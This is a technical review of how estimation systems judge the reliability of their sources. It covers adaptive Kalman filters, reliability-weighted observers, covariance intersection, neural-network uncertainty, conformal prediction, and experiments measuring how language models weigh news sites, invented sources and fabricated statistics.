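Feng, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Decoupled Variational Bayesian Adaptive Kalman Filter for MEMS INS/GNSS Integrated Navigation*, tested filters that combine a car's cheap motion sensors with satellite positions. Their own filter estimates the satellite noise $R$ from recent innovations, within fixed limits, and chooses the size of the process noise from a range set by six preset levels. They compared it with a filter that never adapts, one that adapts only the process noise, and one that estimates both kinds of noise more freely. In simulation, they knew the true noise and could measure how well each filter tracked it:

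| Filter | Error in process noise (0 is perfect) | Relative error in $R$ | NIS values inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adapts | 0.918 | 24% | 78.0% |
| Adapts process noise only | 8.107 | 24% | 83.6% |
| Adapts both freely | 1.227 | 30% | 72.0% |
| Adapts both within limits | 0.011 | 17% | 89.8% |

The filter that freely adapted both sensor noise and process noise did worse on all three measures than the one that never adapted. The filter that adapted only the process noise improved its NIS result, but its estimate of the process noise became far worse. This fits the river example, where a wrong division between sensor noise and prediction error leaves NIS unchanged. The restricted filter did best but still fell short of 95%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reproduce the simulation exactly, because its full settings and records are unavailable.

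They also tested the filters on recordings from one real 27-minute drive, adding satellite outages and artificial position errors. The restricted filter reduced the typical position error from 30.8 to 27.2 metres. Its stated uncertainty hardly improved. The 95% range contained 63.6% of NIS values, compared with 62.6% for the filter that never adapted. During the outages, a version that adapted only $R$ was slightly more accurate than the full method, so adapting the process noise brought no measurable benefit on this drive.

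Both filters were clearly miscalibrated, but the coverage figure does not show in which direction, because NIS values can fall above or below the range. Coverage of 63% could mean that the stated variances were about three times too small or about eight times too large. The artificial errors reached several metres and would have made the filters overconfident while they lasted. The filters may have been underconfident for the rest of the drive. The satellite positions came from a method that is usually accurate to a few centimetres, but the adaptive filter could not assume a standard deviation below 0.6 metres. NEES would have helped to distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the paper reports only NIS.

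### Scoring sources by their past innovations

A filter that estimates $R$ assumes that every sensor measures the right quantity, with more or less noise. Dutta, Vasconcelos and Anubi (2026), in *Source-Reliability Weighted Observer Design for Open Client-Server Networks*, drop this assumption. In their setting, some sources measure the quantity of interest and others report something unrelated, and the system does not know which are which. If nine gauges measure a river at 30 decimetres and six devices send unrelated values that average 40, a plain average of all 15 settles at 34 however long the system runs.

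Their *observer*, an engineering term for a program that estimates a hidden quantity from readings, works as follows:

1. For each source that reports, square the difference between the report and the prediction, and divide by the noise variance that a valid source of that type would have. Call the result $r$.
2. Convert $r$ into a score of $e^{-r/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets how tolerant the test is. With $\tau = 2$, a report one standard deviation from the prediction scores 0.61, and one three standard deviations away scores 0.01.
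3. Move the source's stored reliability score a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the new score. Sources that did not report keep their old scores.
4. Turn the stored score into a weight between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve, and combine the weighted reports with the prediction.

A weight of one half has the same effect as doubling the source's noise variance. Because the weight depends on the source's history, a valid source keeps most of its influence after one bad reading, and an unrelated one gains little from one chance match. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expected gap between the scores of valid and unrelated sources reaches 88% of its final size after 20 reports from each.

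Dutta and colleagues simulated nine valid and six unrelated sources reporting on three changing quantities. An observer that treated every source as valid stayed biased. The reliability-weighted observer was also inaccurate at first, but then separated the valid sources from the unrelated ones and followed the true values almost as closely as an observer that was given the valid sources from the start. The results appear only as graphs, so the size of the remaining errors is hard to judge.

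This method is a numerical form of belief-based updating, and it also depends on good starting beliefs. It assumes that predictions stay near the truth while the system is learning which sources to trust. If the predictions start near the unrelated sources' values, the valid sources get low scores, and the observer may settle on the wrong signal. Having more valid sources doesn't guarantee recovery, because the scores measure distance from the prediction, not agreement among sources. The researchers prove that, under further conditions on the valid readings, the observer's error stays bounded once the weights have separated. They assume that the separation happens and leave its proof to future work.

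### Combining estimates with unknown correlations

Filters often exchange estimates, which creates correlated errors. If a neighbouring county's system sends its estimate to the flood-warning system and both use gauge A, combining their estimates as if they were independent counts the gauge's noise twice. Keeping track of every shared reading is difficult in a large network.

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a cautious rule for this situation in 1997, called *covariance intersection*. For estimates $x_A$ and $x_B$ with variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, it gives

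$$\frac{1}{V} = \frac{\omega}{\sigma_A^2} + \frac{1-\omega}{\sigma_B^2}, \qquad \hat{x} = V\left(\frac{\omega\,x_A}{\sigma_A^2} + \frac{(1-\omega)\,x_B}{\sigma_B^2}\right),$$

where the system chooses $\omega$ between 0 and 1 to make the stated variance $V$ small. Ordinary inverse-variance weighting counts both pieces of information in full, while this rule divides a single full share between them. With one quantity, the best choice is always to use the more accurate source alone. For the gauges beside the barges, that gives a variance of 1, which is also the best result possible with their actual correlation.

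Covariance intersection is more useful when the filters track several quantities. Suppose the flood-warning system estimates the river's level with a variance of 1 and its hourly rise with a variance of 4, while the neighbouring system's variances are 4 and 1. With $\omega = 0.5$, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 for both quantities. If the two systems' errors are independent, the actual variance is 0.8, half the calculated figure. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the actual variance is 1.44, still below the calculated figure. Inverse-variance weighting would produce the same estimates here but give a variance of 0.8 whether the errors were independent or perfectly correlated.

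The stated combined variance is never too low, whatever the correlation, as long as neither filter's own stated variance is too low. If both filters' stated variances are four times too small, the combined variance can be up to 3.6 times too small.

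## Tests of neural networks that state their own uncertainty

An adaptive filter estimates a sensor's noise from recent innovations, so it needs many readings to detect a change. A neural network can instead estimate the error of each reading from the raw data behind it. Suppose the flood-warning system adds a camera pointed at the painted staff, and a network reads the water level from each image. The network can learn in training that its readings are less accurate in fog, and then output a larger variance for the first foggy image it receives in use.

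### How a network learns a variance

For each image, the network outputs a level and a variance $v$. Its developers train it on images for which they know the true level. If $e$ is the error in the level, the *Gaussian loss* is

$$L = \frac{e^2}{2v} + \frac{1}{2}\ln v ,$$

and training adjusts the network to make the average loss small. The first term penalises errors, but less when $v$ is large. The second term penalises a large $v$, so the network can't reduce its loss by always outputting a huge variance.

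Take all the images for which the network outputs the same $v$, and let $s$ be their average squared error. Their average loss is $s/(2v) + \frac{1}{2}\ln v$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{1}{2v} - \frac{s}{2v^2} = \frac{v-s}{2v^2} .$$

This derivative is negative when $v$ is below $s$ and positive when $v$ is above it, so the loss is smallest when the stated variance equals the expected squared error. If $s$ is 4, the loss is 1.19 at $v = 4$, 2.00 at $v = 1$ and 1.51 at $v = 16$. Understating the variance by a factor of four therefore raises the loss more than overstating it by the same factor.

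This result holds for the training data. A network that has partly memorised the training levels makes smaller errors on those images than on new ones, so it learns variances that are too small. Developers can correct the variances on held-out data, but *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) found that a flexible correction curve generally did not improve the fit and sometimes made it worse by overfitting.

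The loss also gives the network no information about images unlike any in its training data. To estimate this *model uncertainty*, developers often train a *deep ensemble*, a set of networks with different random starting points. *Dropout* takes less computation. It runs one network several times, with different random parts switched off each time. In both cases, the system adds the variance between the predictions to the average stated variance. If five networks predict 30, 31, 32, 33 and 34 decimetres, each with a stated variance of 1, the total is 2 + 1 = 3. But networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction, which makes the total too small.

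### Three ways to be right about uncertainty

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. Evaluators can check the calibration of variances by grouping reports with the same stated variance and comparing that variance with the group's average squared error. Ranking measures whether reports with larger stated variances tend to have larger errors. A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

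Suppose half the nights are clear and half are foggy, and the camera's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on clear nights and 3 in fog. The table compares four networks that make the same errors but state different standard deviations.

| Stated standard deviation (clear, fog) | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage in fog | Average squared error ÷ stated variance | Ranks fog as worse? |
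|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (correct) | 95% | 95% | 1 | Yes |
| 2.24 every night | 93% | 86% | 1 | No |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 67% | 67% | 4 | Yes |
| 3 and 1 (swapped) | 74% | 49% | 0.11 on clear nights, 9 in fog | No, reversed |

The second network is well calibrated by this measure and has nearly the right coverage, but its stated uncertainty doesn't distinguish good images from bad ones. The third ranks the nights perfectly but is overconfident on all of them. Its error is easier to fix, because doubling every stated standard deviation would correct it.

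### Networks inside tracking filters

Russell and Reale (2019), in *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, tested whether learned variances improve a Kalman filter. In their simulation, a network estimated an object's three-dimensional position from each video frame, and the filter combined these positions to estimate its velocity. They gave the filter the same position estimates in each test and changed only the uncertainty attached to them. The conventional method used one fixed set of variances and correlations for all frames. In the learned version, a network trained with the Gaussian loss, extended to several quantities, predicted a separate set for each frame.

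They then randomly altered the colours of the images, which had not happened in training, and used dropout to measure model uncertainty. The table gives the average error in velocity.

| Uncertainty given to the filter | Familiar images | Altered colours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.00 mm/s | 2.14 mm/s |
| Learned from the training errors | 1.36 mm/s | 1.87 mm/s |
| Learned, plus model uncertainty | not reported | 1.56 mm/s |

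On images with altered colours, the combined method's error was close to the 1.46 mm/s that the filter achieved when the researchers trained the uncertainty estimates on those images. On familiar images, learning the variances without the correlations reduced the error only to 1.87 mm/s, so most of the improvement came from the correlations.

These results show better weighting, but they don't show that the variances were the right size. The filter assumed constant velocity with no process noise, so after a few frames its estimates depended mainly on the ratios between the measurement variances, as with the two gauges. Multiplying all the variances by ten would hardly change the estimates.

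Russell and Reale also trained the uncertainty through the filter, adjusting the network to reduce the error in the filter's final estimate. This made no difference in the simulation. But on real driving videos, the network's errors were strongly correlated from one frame to the next, while the standard filter assumed they were independent. The position error per pair of frames was 0.162 metres with variances learned with the Gaussian loss, 0.147 with fixed variances and 0.138 with variances trained through the filter. Training through the filter compensated for the false assumption by increasing the variances of correlated measurements. A variance trained this way can be the most useful weight for a measurement without accurately estimating its error.

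KalmanNet, introduced in 2021, uses a neural network to calculate the gain of a Kalman filter. Klein, Revach and colleagues (2021) showed in *Uncertainty in Data-Driven Kalman Filtering for Partially Known State-Space Models* how to recover the filter's stated variance from that gain. When the filter estimates a single quantity, the variance of the final estimate is the gain times the sensor's noise variance, $KR$.

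In one simulation, the tracked quantity kept 90% of its value at each step, but the researchers set both the ordinary Kalman filter and KalmanNet to assume that it kept only 50%. The ordinary filter underestimated its own error, while KalmanNet's error estimate stayed close to the actual error. KalmanNet had learned a suitable gain from examples with known true values. However, the designer has to supply $R$, the variance of the sensor's noise, so the method does not estimate the sensor's reliability. If the supplied $R$ is four times too small, the error variance that KalmanNet reports is also four times too small.

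Dahan, Revach and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian KalmanNet*, removed the need for $R$. Their filter uses dropout to produce 20 versions of the gain at each step, each of which gives an estimate. It outputs the average of these estimates and uses their variance as its uncertainty. In a simulated pendulum test, the ordinary filter assumed a sensor noise 100 times too small. The researchers scored each method by the logarithm of its average NEES, for which 0 is ideal and positive values mean overconfidence. At one noise level, the ordinary filter scored 4.12, a network that output its own variance scored 0.22, and Bayesian KalmanNet scored −0.08.

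Dahan and colleagues acknowledge that the wrong noise figure affected only the ordinary filter. The networks did not use it, so the test does not show how their stated uncertainty responds to a change after training. In a simulated vehicle-tracking test, every method was overconfident. The training loss may have contributed. As written, it uses the absolute difference between the squared error and the stated variance. On average, that difference is smallest when the stated variance equals the median squared error, which for normal errors is only about 45% of the mean.

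### What happens when conditions change

Suppose the camera's lens gets dirty and the standard deviation of its errors doubles from 1 to 2, but the network still states 1. Its 95% interval extends 1.96 either side of the reading, which is now 0.98 standard deviations, so the interval covers about 67% of true levels. The wrong standard deviation also leads to wrong weights if the system combines the camera with gauge B, whose noise variance is 4. The two should now have equal weights and a combined variance of 2, but the system gives the camera a weight of 0.8. This raises the actual variance to 2.72, while the stated variance is 0.8.

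Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. They compared results on test data like the training data, under a moderate shift in which the two still overlapped, and under a severe shift. The severe shifts included concrete older than any in the training data, an engine fault absent from the training data, and an air-quality sensor's first winter. The researchers tuned every method on the original data only, because developers of a real system wouldn't have outcomes from the new conditions in advance.

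Some of the methods used *conformal prediction*, which sets the width of an interval from errors on held-out data. In the simplest form, the system finds the error size that 95% of held-out errors stay below, and extends every interval that far on either side of the prediction. If new cases are interchangeable with the held-out ones, the intervals will cover at least 95% of true values on average, however poor the underlying model is. A weighted version gives more influence to held-out cases that resemble the new one. If too few cases resemble it, the method returns an infinite interval, which is effectively no answer.

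| Method | Coverage, same conditions | Coverage, moderate shift | Coverage, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% |
| Simple conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Weighted conformal prediction (answered cases only) | 96% | 95% | 88% |

Under severe shift, the weighted method gave no answer in an average of 85% of cases across the datasets. On the concrete data, it answered 3% of cases and covered only 67% of those. Among the 11 methods that always answered, average coverage under severe shift ranged from 40% to 75%. Tuning on the original data did not reliably help, because improvements there were almost uncorrelated with improvements under severe shift.

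The deep ensemble still ranked its errors fairly well under severe shift, with a median correlation of 0.65 across the datasets between interval width and actual error. The networks' predictions differed more where the errors were larger, but not by enough to maintain coverage. This resembles the third network in the fog example. Lawal and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that rescaling the intervals with outcomes from the new conditions could restore coverage.

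The air-quality data are the closest of the seven to a source that becomes less reliable. A cheap sensor device stood beside an accurate reference instrument on an Italian road. Using data from before December 2004, the models learned to predict the instrument's carbon monoxide readings from the device's output. The deep ensemble's monthly coverage was 77–84% from December to March, compared with at least 93% on held-out hours from before December. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, but winter weather and the ageing of the sensors had changed how the inputs related to the true concentration. Coverage was already low in December, without an earlier decline.

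A change in the inputs is easier to detect. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) reports that its method's confidence fell clearly on six datasets when the researchers added strong random noise to the inputs. This is useful for detecting a dirty lens, but much less useful for detecting a sensor that drifts while still producing plausible readings.

Correcting confidence before deployment does not solve the problem either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested *temperature scaling* on models that classify satellite images. This method divides a classifier's raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data, in this case clear images. Under heavy simulated cloud, one group of models had a calibration error of 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. Ensembles helped only partly.

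Held-out data can mislead even when conditions stay the same. In the engine data, each engine supplies many readings. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated on readings from engines the model had also trained on, the simple conformal method's coverage of new engines fell from 96% to 90%. A designer who wants reliable intervals for new sources should therefore hold out whole sources rather than individual reports.

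### Replacing part of a report with "don't know"

A system can also reduce a source's influence without changing its variance. In *Dempster–Shafer theory*, a source divides one unit of belief among sets of possible answers. Belief placed on the set of all answers means "don't know". *Evidential discounting* multiplies the source's other beliefs by a factor $r$ and moves the belief this removes to "don't know". If the warden's report puts 0.9 on a flood and 0.1 on "don't know", a factor of 0.6 changes these to 0.54 and 0.46 and leaves belief in a dry bank at zero.

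In *Negation-Aware Weighted Information Fusion for Reliable Evidential Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) estimate the factor from labelled training data. They treat each measured feature, such as one medical test result, as a source. A source's reliability $G$ is 1 minus half the average squared distance between its probabilities and the correct answer. They combine $G$ with $I$, the share of belief not assigned to "don't know", to get the factor $r = \sqrt{G\,I}$.

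$G$ is not the share of reports that are correct. A source that guesses at random between two answers, always with full confidence, has a $G$ of 0.5 and an $r$ of 0.71. Discounting keeps 71% of that source's belief, whereas the log-odds formula would give it no weight. On eight small datasets, discounting raised average accuracy only from 87.02% to 87.34%. The researchers did not compare the reliability estimates with the sources' accuracy on new data. They tested the method with noise but added it to both the training and test data, so they did not test conditions that differed from training.

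For each input, an *evidential network* outputs an amount of evidence for every possible answer, which the system treats like a count of past cases. The usual prior adds one imaginary case per answer, so evidence of 8 for a flood and 0 for a dry bank gives a flood probability of 9/10. The uncertainty is the prior's share of the total, 2/10. A single run of one network gives both figures, so the method needs much less computation than an ensemble.

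But the evidence is not a real count, because a common class of training losses pushes the total towards a fixed target, as Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*. If there are two possible answers and the developers set the regularisation parameter $\lambda$ to 0.01, the target is $2 + 1/\lambda = 102$ for every familiar input. The stated uncertainty is then about 2%, whether they train on a thousand examples or a million. In experiments, accuracy rose with more training data, but this uncertainty hardly changed. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, also concluded that such measures are relative, not absolute.

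Researchers who have replied so far accept much of this criticism. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) interpret the figure as uncertainty about the answer probabilities for a given input, treating the network itself as fixed. They accept that it does not shrink to zero with unlimited data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses evidential learning and defends it as a practical heuristic that gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that evidential networks can be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. For better uncertainty estimates, Shen and colleagues recommend training several networks on different samples of the data, then training one network to reproduce their disagreement. This takes more computation, but it was better at detecting both unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers.

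### Adjusting intervals as outcomes arrive

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed *adaptive conformal inference* in 2021 for data whose behaviour changes over time. It uses each outcome to correct the width of later intervals. A version for the camera, with a target of 95% coverage, works as follows:

1. Keep a record of past errors, each divided by the standard deviation that the network stated for it. Set the *working miss rate* $a$ to 0.05.
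2. For a new image, find the ratio that only a share $a$ of the recorded ratios exceed. Multiply it by the standard deviation the network states for this image, and extend the interval that far either side of the reading.
3. When the outcome arrives, set $m$ to 1 if the true level was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside. Add the new ratio to the record.
4. Replace $a$ with $a + \gamma(0.05 - m)$, where $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment, and return to step 2.

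With $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $a$ from 0.05 to 0.0405, which widens the next interval. A hit raises $a$ by 0.0005, which narrows it slightly, so 19 hits cancel one miss. Six misses in a row would push $a$ below zero. The system then uses an unlimited interval until enough hits bring $a$ back up.

The coverage guarantee follows from this feedback. An interval is unlimited when $a$ is below 0 and empty when $a$ is above 1, so $a$ can never move more than $\gamma$ outside that range. Adding up all the changes to $a$ over $T$ outcomes gives

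$$\left|\frac{\text{number of misses}}{T} - 0.05\right| \le \frac{0.95 + \gamma}{\gamma T} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.01$, coverage is guaranteed to be within 1 percentage point of 95% over 10,000 outcomes, but only within 10 points over 1,000. A larger $\gamma$ gives a tighter guarantee but makes the widths jump more after each miss. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the errors arise, so it holds even if the lens gets dirty or the network was badly calibrated from the start.

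The method needs outcomes, so the system can no longer correct $a$ if the surveyor stops reading the staff. If the surveyor's readings are biased, the intervals will cover those readings instead of the true level. Because $a$ changes only with past hits and misses, the method also relies on the network to distinguish easy images from hard ones. It therefore suits a deep ensemble that ranks its errors well but understates their size.

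A system can have the right coverage on average even if its individual intervals are wrong. One that returned an unlimited interval 95% of the time and an empty one otherwise would have exactly 95% coverage but give no information about the river. A less extreme case is a camera system that uses the same interval width every night. In the earlier example, an interval of 4.93 decimetres either side gives 95% coverage overall, but nearly 100% on clear nights and 90% in fog.

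The system could run the procedure separately for clear and foggy hours, which would give each its own guarantee but fewer outcomes. If 5% of the hours in a year are foggy, the system gets about 438 foggy outcomes, and with $\gamma = 0.01$ the guarantee for fog allows coverage as low as 73%.

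## Experiments on language models told who is speaking

Researchers could compare the variances those networks output with the networks' actual errors. A language model that reads a newspaper report usually outputs only an answer, so researchers have to infer how much weight it gave the newspaper. They typically attribute the same claim to different named sources and measure how much the model's answer changes.

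### Learn2Discern

Ashkinaze and colleagues did this with real news sites in a benchmark called Learn2Discern. Each trial had four steps:

1. Ask the model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973.
2. Multiply the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3 to produce a claim.
3. Tell the model that a particular news site gave this figure, and ask for its answer again.
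4. Record the size of the update, which is the difference between the two answers.

The 132 sites covered two levels of reliability and three of popularity, with 22 sites in each combination. The reliability score combined several existing sets of ratings. Many of the 4,248 questions were about survey results or national statistics so specific that the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. The researchers ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models: seven OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two Gemini Flash models and three open models. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the results do not cover the newest systems.

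The researchers used a rank correlation to measure how much updates depended on a site's reliability. It would be 1 if a more reliable site always produced a larger update, and 0 if reliability made no difference. The models scored between 0.02 and 0.06, with GPT-5 at 0.03. Updates depended slightly more on a site's popularity (an overall correlation of 0.07) than on its reliability (0.03).

Even an ideal reasoner would score well below 1 on this measure. A question about a population in the millions produces larger updates than one about a percentage, whatever the source. A model that already knows the answer should also ignore a false claim from any site, and the models kept their first answer in 48% of trials. A second measure avoids the problem of scale by comparing pairs of trials with the same question and multiplier. The more reliable site produced the larger update in 51–52% of pairs,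 counting ties as half. If half the pairs were ties, 52% overall would mean 54% among the rest, which is still close to chance.

Larger and newer models were better at judging claims but no more sensitive to the reliability of the source. When GPT-5's first answer was right and the claim was wrong, it kept its answer 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model check a claim, while judging a news site requires specific knowledge of that site.

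The models also made better use of claims on subjects they already knew well. Across 65 combinations of model and question set, the ratio of good updates to bad ones correlated at 0.58 with the accuracy of the models' first answers. The simulated agents that judged sources by their own beliefs had the same weakness, because they needed accurate background knowledge to tell good sources from bad ones.

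The researchers attached claims to sites at random, so in this experiment the reliable sites were no more accurate than the unreliable ones. This isolates the effect of the site's name, but in real searches a reliable site's figures are more often right. A model that judges only the content of claims could therefore favour reliable sites in real searches.

A real search also gives the model more information than Learn2Discern, which supplies one figure and one name. The search engine selects the pages, which may show a date, an author and a method, and the model can often open a second page to check the first. The researchers tested part of this difference on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini by telling them that a web search had confirmed the site's answer, or by presenting the claim as a retrieved snippet. The correlations stayed between 0.00 and 0.04, and none was clearly different from zero.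 This makes it unlikely that the models ignored reliability only because they were given the site's answer second-hand, but it does not show how they would behave with full pages.

### Poor estimates and unused estimates

A model may respond weakly to reliability because it misjudges the sites, or because it judges them well but does not act on the judgement. One of the prompts in Learn2Discern helps to separate these causes. It told the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1, then to update more for a more reliable site. The researchers could then make three comparisons:

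| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's rating of a site and the outside rating | 0.41 |
| Size of update and the model's own rating | 0.46 |
| Size of update and the outside rating | 0.09 |

The first figure, which measures how well the models estimated reliability, and the second, which measures how closely they applied their estimates, were both moderate. If the models had followed their own ratings perfectly, their updates would have correlated with the outside ratings at about 0.41. If their ratings had been perfect but they had followed them as loosely as they did, the correlation would have been about 0.46. Improving either ability alone would therefore leave a large gap.

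If reliability affected the update only through the rating, the two weaknesses together would produce a correlation of about 0.41 × 0.46 = 0.19. The observed correlation was only half that. The calculation is rough, because the 0.41 compares sites, while the 0.46 and the observed correlation compare individual trials. But the shortfall may mean that the models acted most on the inaccurate parts of their ratings, for instance by treating a popular site as reliable.

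The 0.46 also comes from a prompt with instructions to give a rating and use it. Without those instructions, a model may never form a rating.

The researchers tested three other prompts. One described the task as Bayesian updating and told the model to weight the evidence by the site's reliability. This made updates depend more on reliability, but the models changed their answers too much and abandoned correct ones more often. Another told the model to check its original answer before changing it, which helped it keep correct answers. The third asked for step-by-step reasoning, which improved two measures of how well updates tracked the accuracy of the claims. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend adding such instructions to search systems. The instructions cost little, but even the rating prompt raised the correlation with actual reliability only to 0.09.

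### Types of source

A model may have learned many things about a real news site besides its reliability, such as its politics. *Whose Facts Win?* avoids this problem by using invented sources and facts. The prompt contains two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables differ in one value, such as a date of birth, and both values are equally plausible. The researchers measured the probability that a model gave each value, then attributed the tables to different sources and measured the change. If attributing one table to a government office and the other to a social media user raises the probability of the value in the government office's table from 50% to 70%, the model's preference for the government source is 20 percentage points.

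The experiments covered 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All 13 preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven ranked government offices and newspapers above private individuals and social media users, and government came first in the combined ranking. Every model favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. Age, gender and academic titles had only weak effects.

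The ranking is consistent, but the experiment can't show whether it is calibrated, because the facts are invented and there are no true values to check it against. A government office may deserve more trust than an anonymous user about a building permit, but less about a street protest the user attended.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model favoured the same source as it did when choosing between conflicting facts, and favoured it more strongly. In 38, it significantly preferred one source when asked directly and the other when choosing between facts. Testing a model only by asking it to rate sources could therefore mislead a designer about how it uses them.

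### Presentation against consensus

A model can also judge a source by how carefully it seems to have worked. Each trial in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) presented a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as a company's customer retention rate. In the main comparison, one source disagreed with the rest, and the researchers varied only how it presented its estimate: as a bare claim, with a plausible method, with valid statistics, or with impossible statistics.

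In one of the impossible versions, a study of 2,400 customers reported a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. A sample of that size should give an interval about 3.5 points wide for a retention rate of about 75%. The researchers scored the model's final estimate from 0 (matching the average of the other sources) to 1 (matching the dissenter). They also tested a system prompt that listed the exact statistical checks needed to detect the fabrication. The table gives the average scores. Those for the checklist were calculated from the reported changes.

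| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

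A bare claim from the dissenter had almost no influence. When the dissenter described a plausible method, the models moved a long way from the consensus, which can be reasonable, since one careful study may be worth more than three opinions. Adding valid statistics increased the dissenter's influence further. Impossible statistics, which should have added no influence, added about 74% as much as valid ones.

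The models could detect some of these errors. When they reviewed the dissenter's retention claim on its own, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the claim in only 12–29% of cases, and even when they did, they still endorsed the source about half to three quarters of the time. No model identified the impossible figure in the marketing scenario more than 23% of the time, even in isolation, so the models failed there at least partly because they couldn't detect the error.

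Pradhan and Goley also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of the Qwen and OLMo models to tell valid statistics from impossible ones. They trained the classifiers on one subject and tested them on another. When the model read the claim alone, the average score was 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo, where 0.5 is chance. With four sources, it fell to 0.52 and 0.56. This suggests that in the longer conversation these two models mostly fail to check the statistics, rather than checking them and then failing to use the result.

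The researchers conclude that their prompts produced blanket scepticism, because the models that became less willing to follow impossible statistics also became less willing to follow valid ones. That conclusion seems too strong for the checklist, which widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in all six models (from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4, for example). But some models also discounted valid evidence more, and others followed impossible evidence more. Writing such a checklist in practice also requires knowing in advance which errors to expect.

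### Recognising a better source and following it

Learn2Discern required models to have prior information about each site, whereas *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) supplied each source's record in the prompt. Two sources disagreed about a fact, such as where an object was. Earlier checks had confirmed 7 of 8 reports from one source and 4 of 8 from the other. With a uniform prior, those records give estimated reliabilities of 80% and 50%. If nothing else separates the reports, the model should always choose the one from the source with the better record. Swapping the two records should therefore change every choice, an effect of 100 percentage points.

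The researchers asked each model, in separate requests, which source had the better record and which report it accepted. They also varied when an event happened, which can matter to the answer, and the order of the reports in the text, which should not. The table shows seven of the 13 models, with effects in percentage points. A minus sign in the last column means the model favoured the opposite position in the text.

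| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of event time | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 | 52 | −44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 44 | −8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 68 | −14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 25 | −2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 58 | 6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 87 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

All seven models could identify the better source, but when making choices they ranged from ignoring the records completely to always following them. Most did well when a trusted record settled the question, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this difference.

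The researchers then changed the prompt for three Qwen models without adding evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts in prose raised the effect of swapping records from 1 to 26 points. Organising the same facts into a structured list made no further difference. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 points. Qwen3.6-27B ended at 65 points, but the smaller Qwen3.5-9B never exceeded 1 point.

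These gains are much larger than those from similar instructions in Learn2Discern, though the measures differ. One likely reason is that the prompt here contained the sources' records, so the models only had to apply a reliability estimate, while in Learn2Discern they also had to produce one.

### Stated accuracy and Bayes' rule

The most direct way to supply a reliability estimate is to state a percentage. Suppose a question has four options and a predictor names the right one with probability $r$, otherwise choosing at random among the other three. Compared with any other option, the predictor is

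$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

times as likely to name an option if it is the right one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the named option by this ratio. The ratio is 1 at 25% accuracy and 57 at 95%. At 5% it is about 0.16, which should make the named option less likely.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* compares two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, with this standard. Both followed a predictor that was never right, and both responded too weakly to changes in the stated accuracy. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the named option by 361. On average it multiplied them by about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

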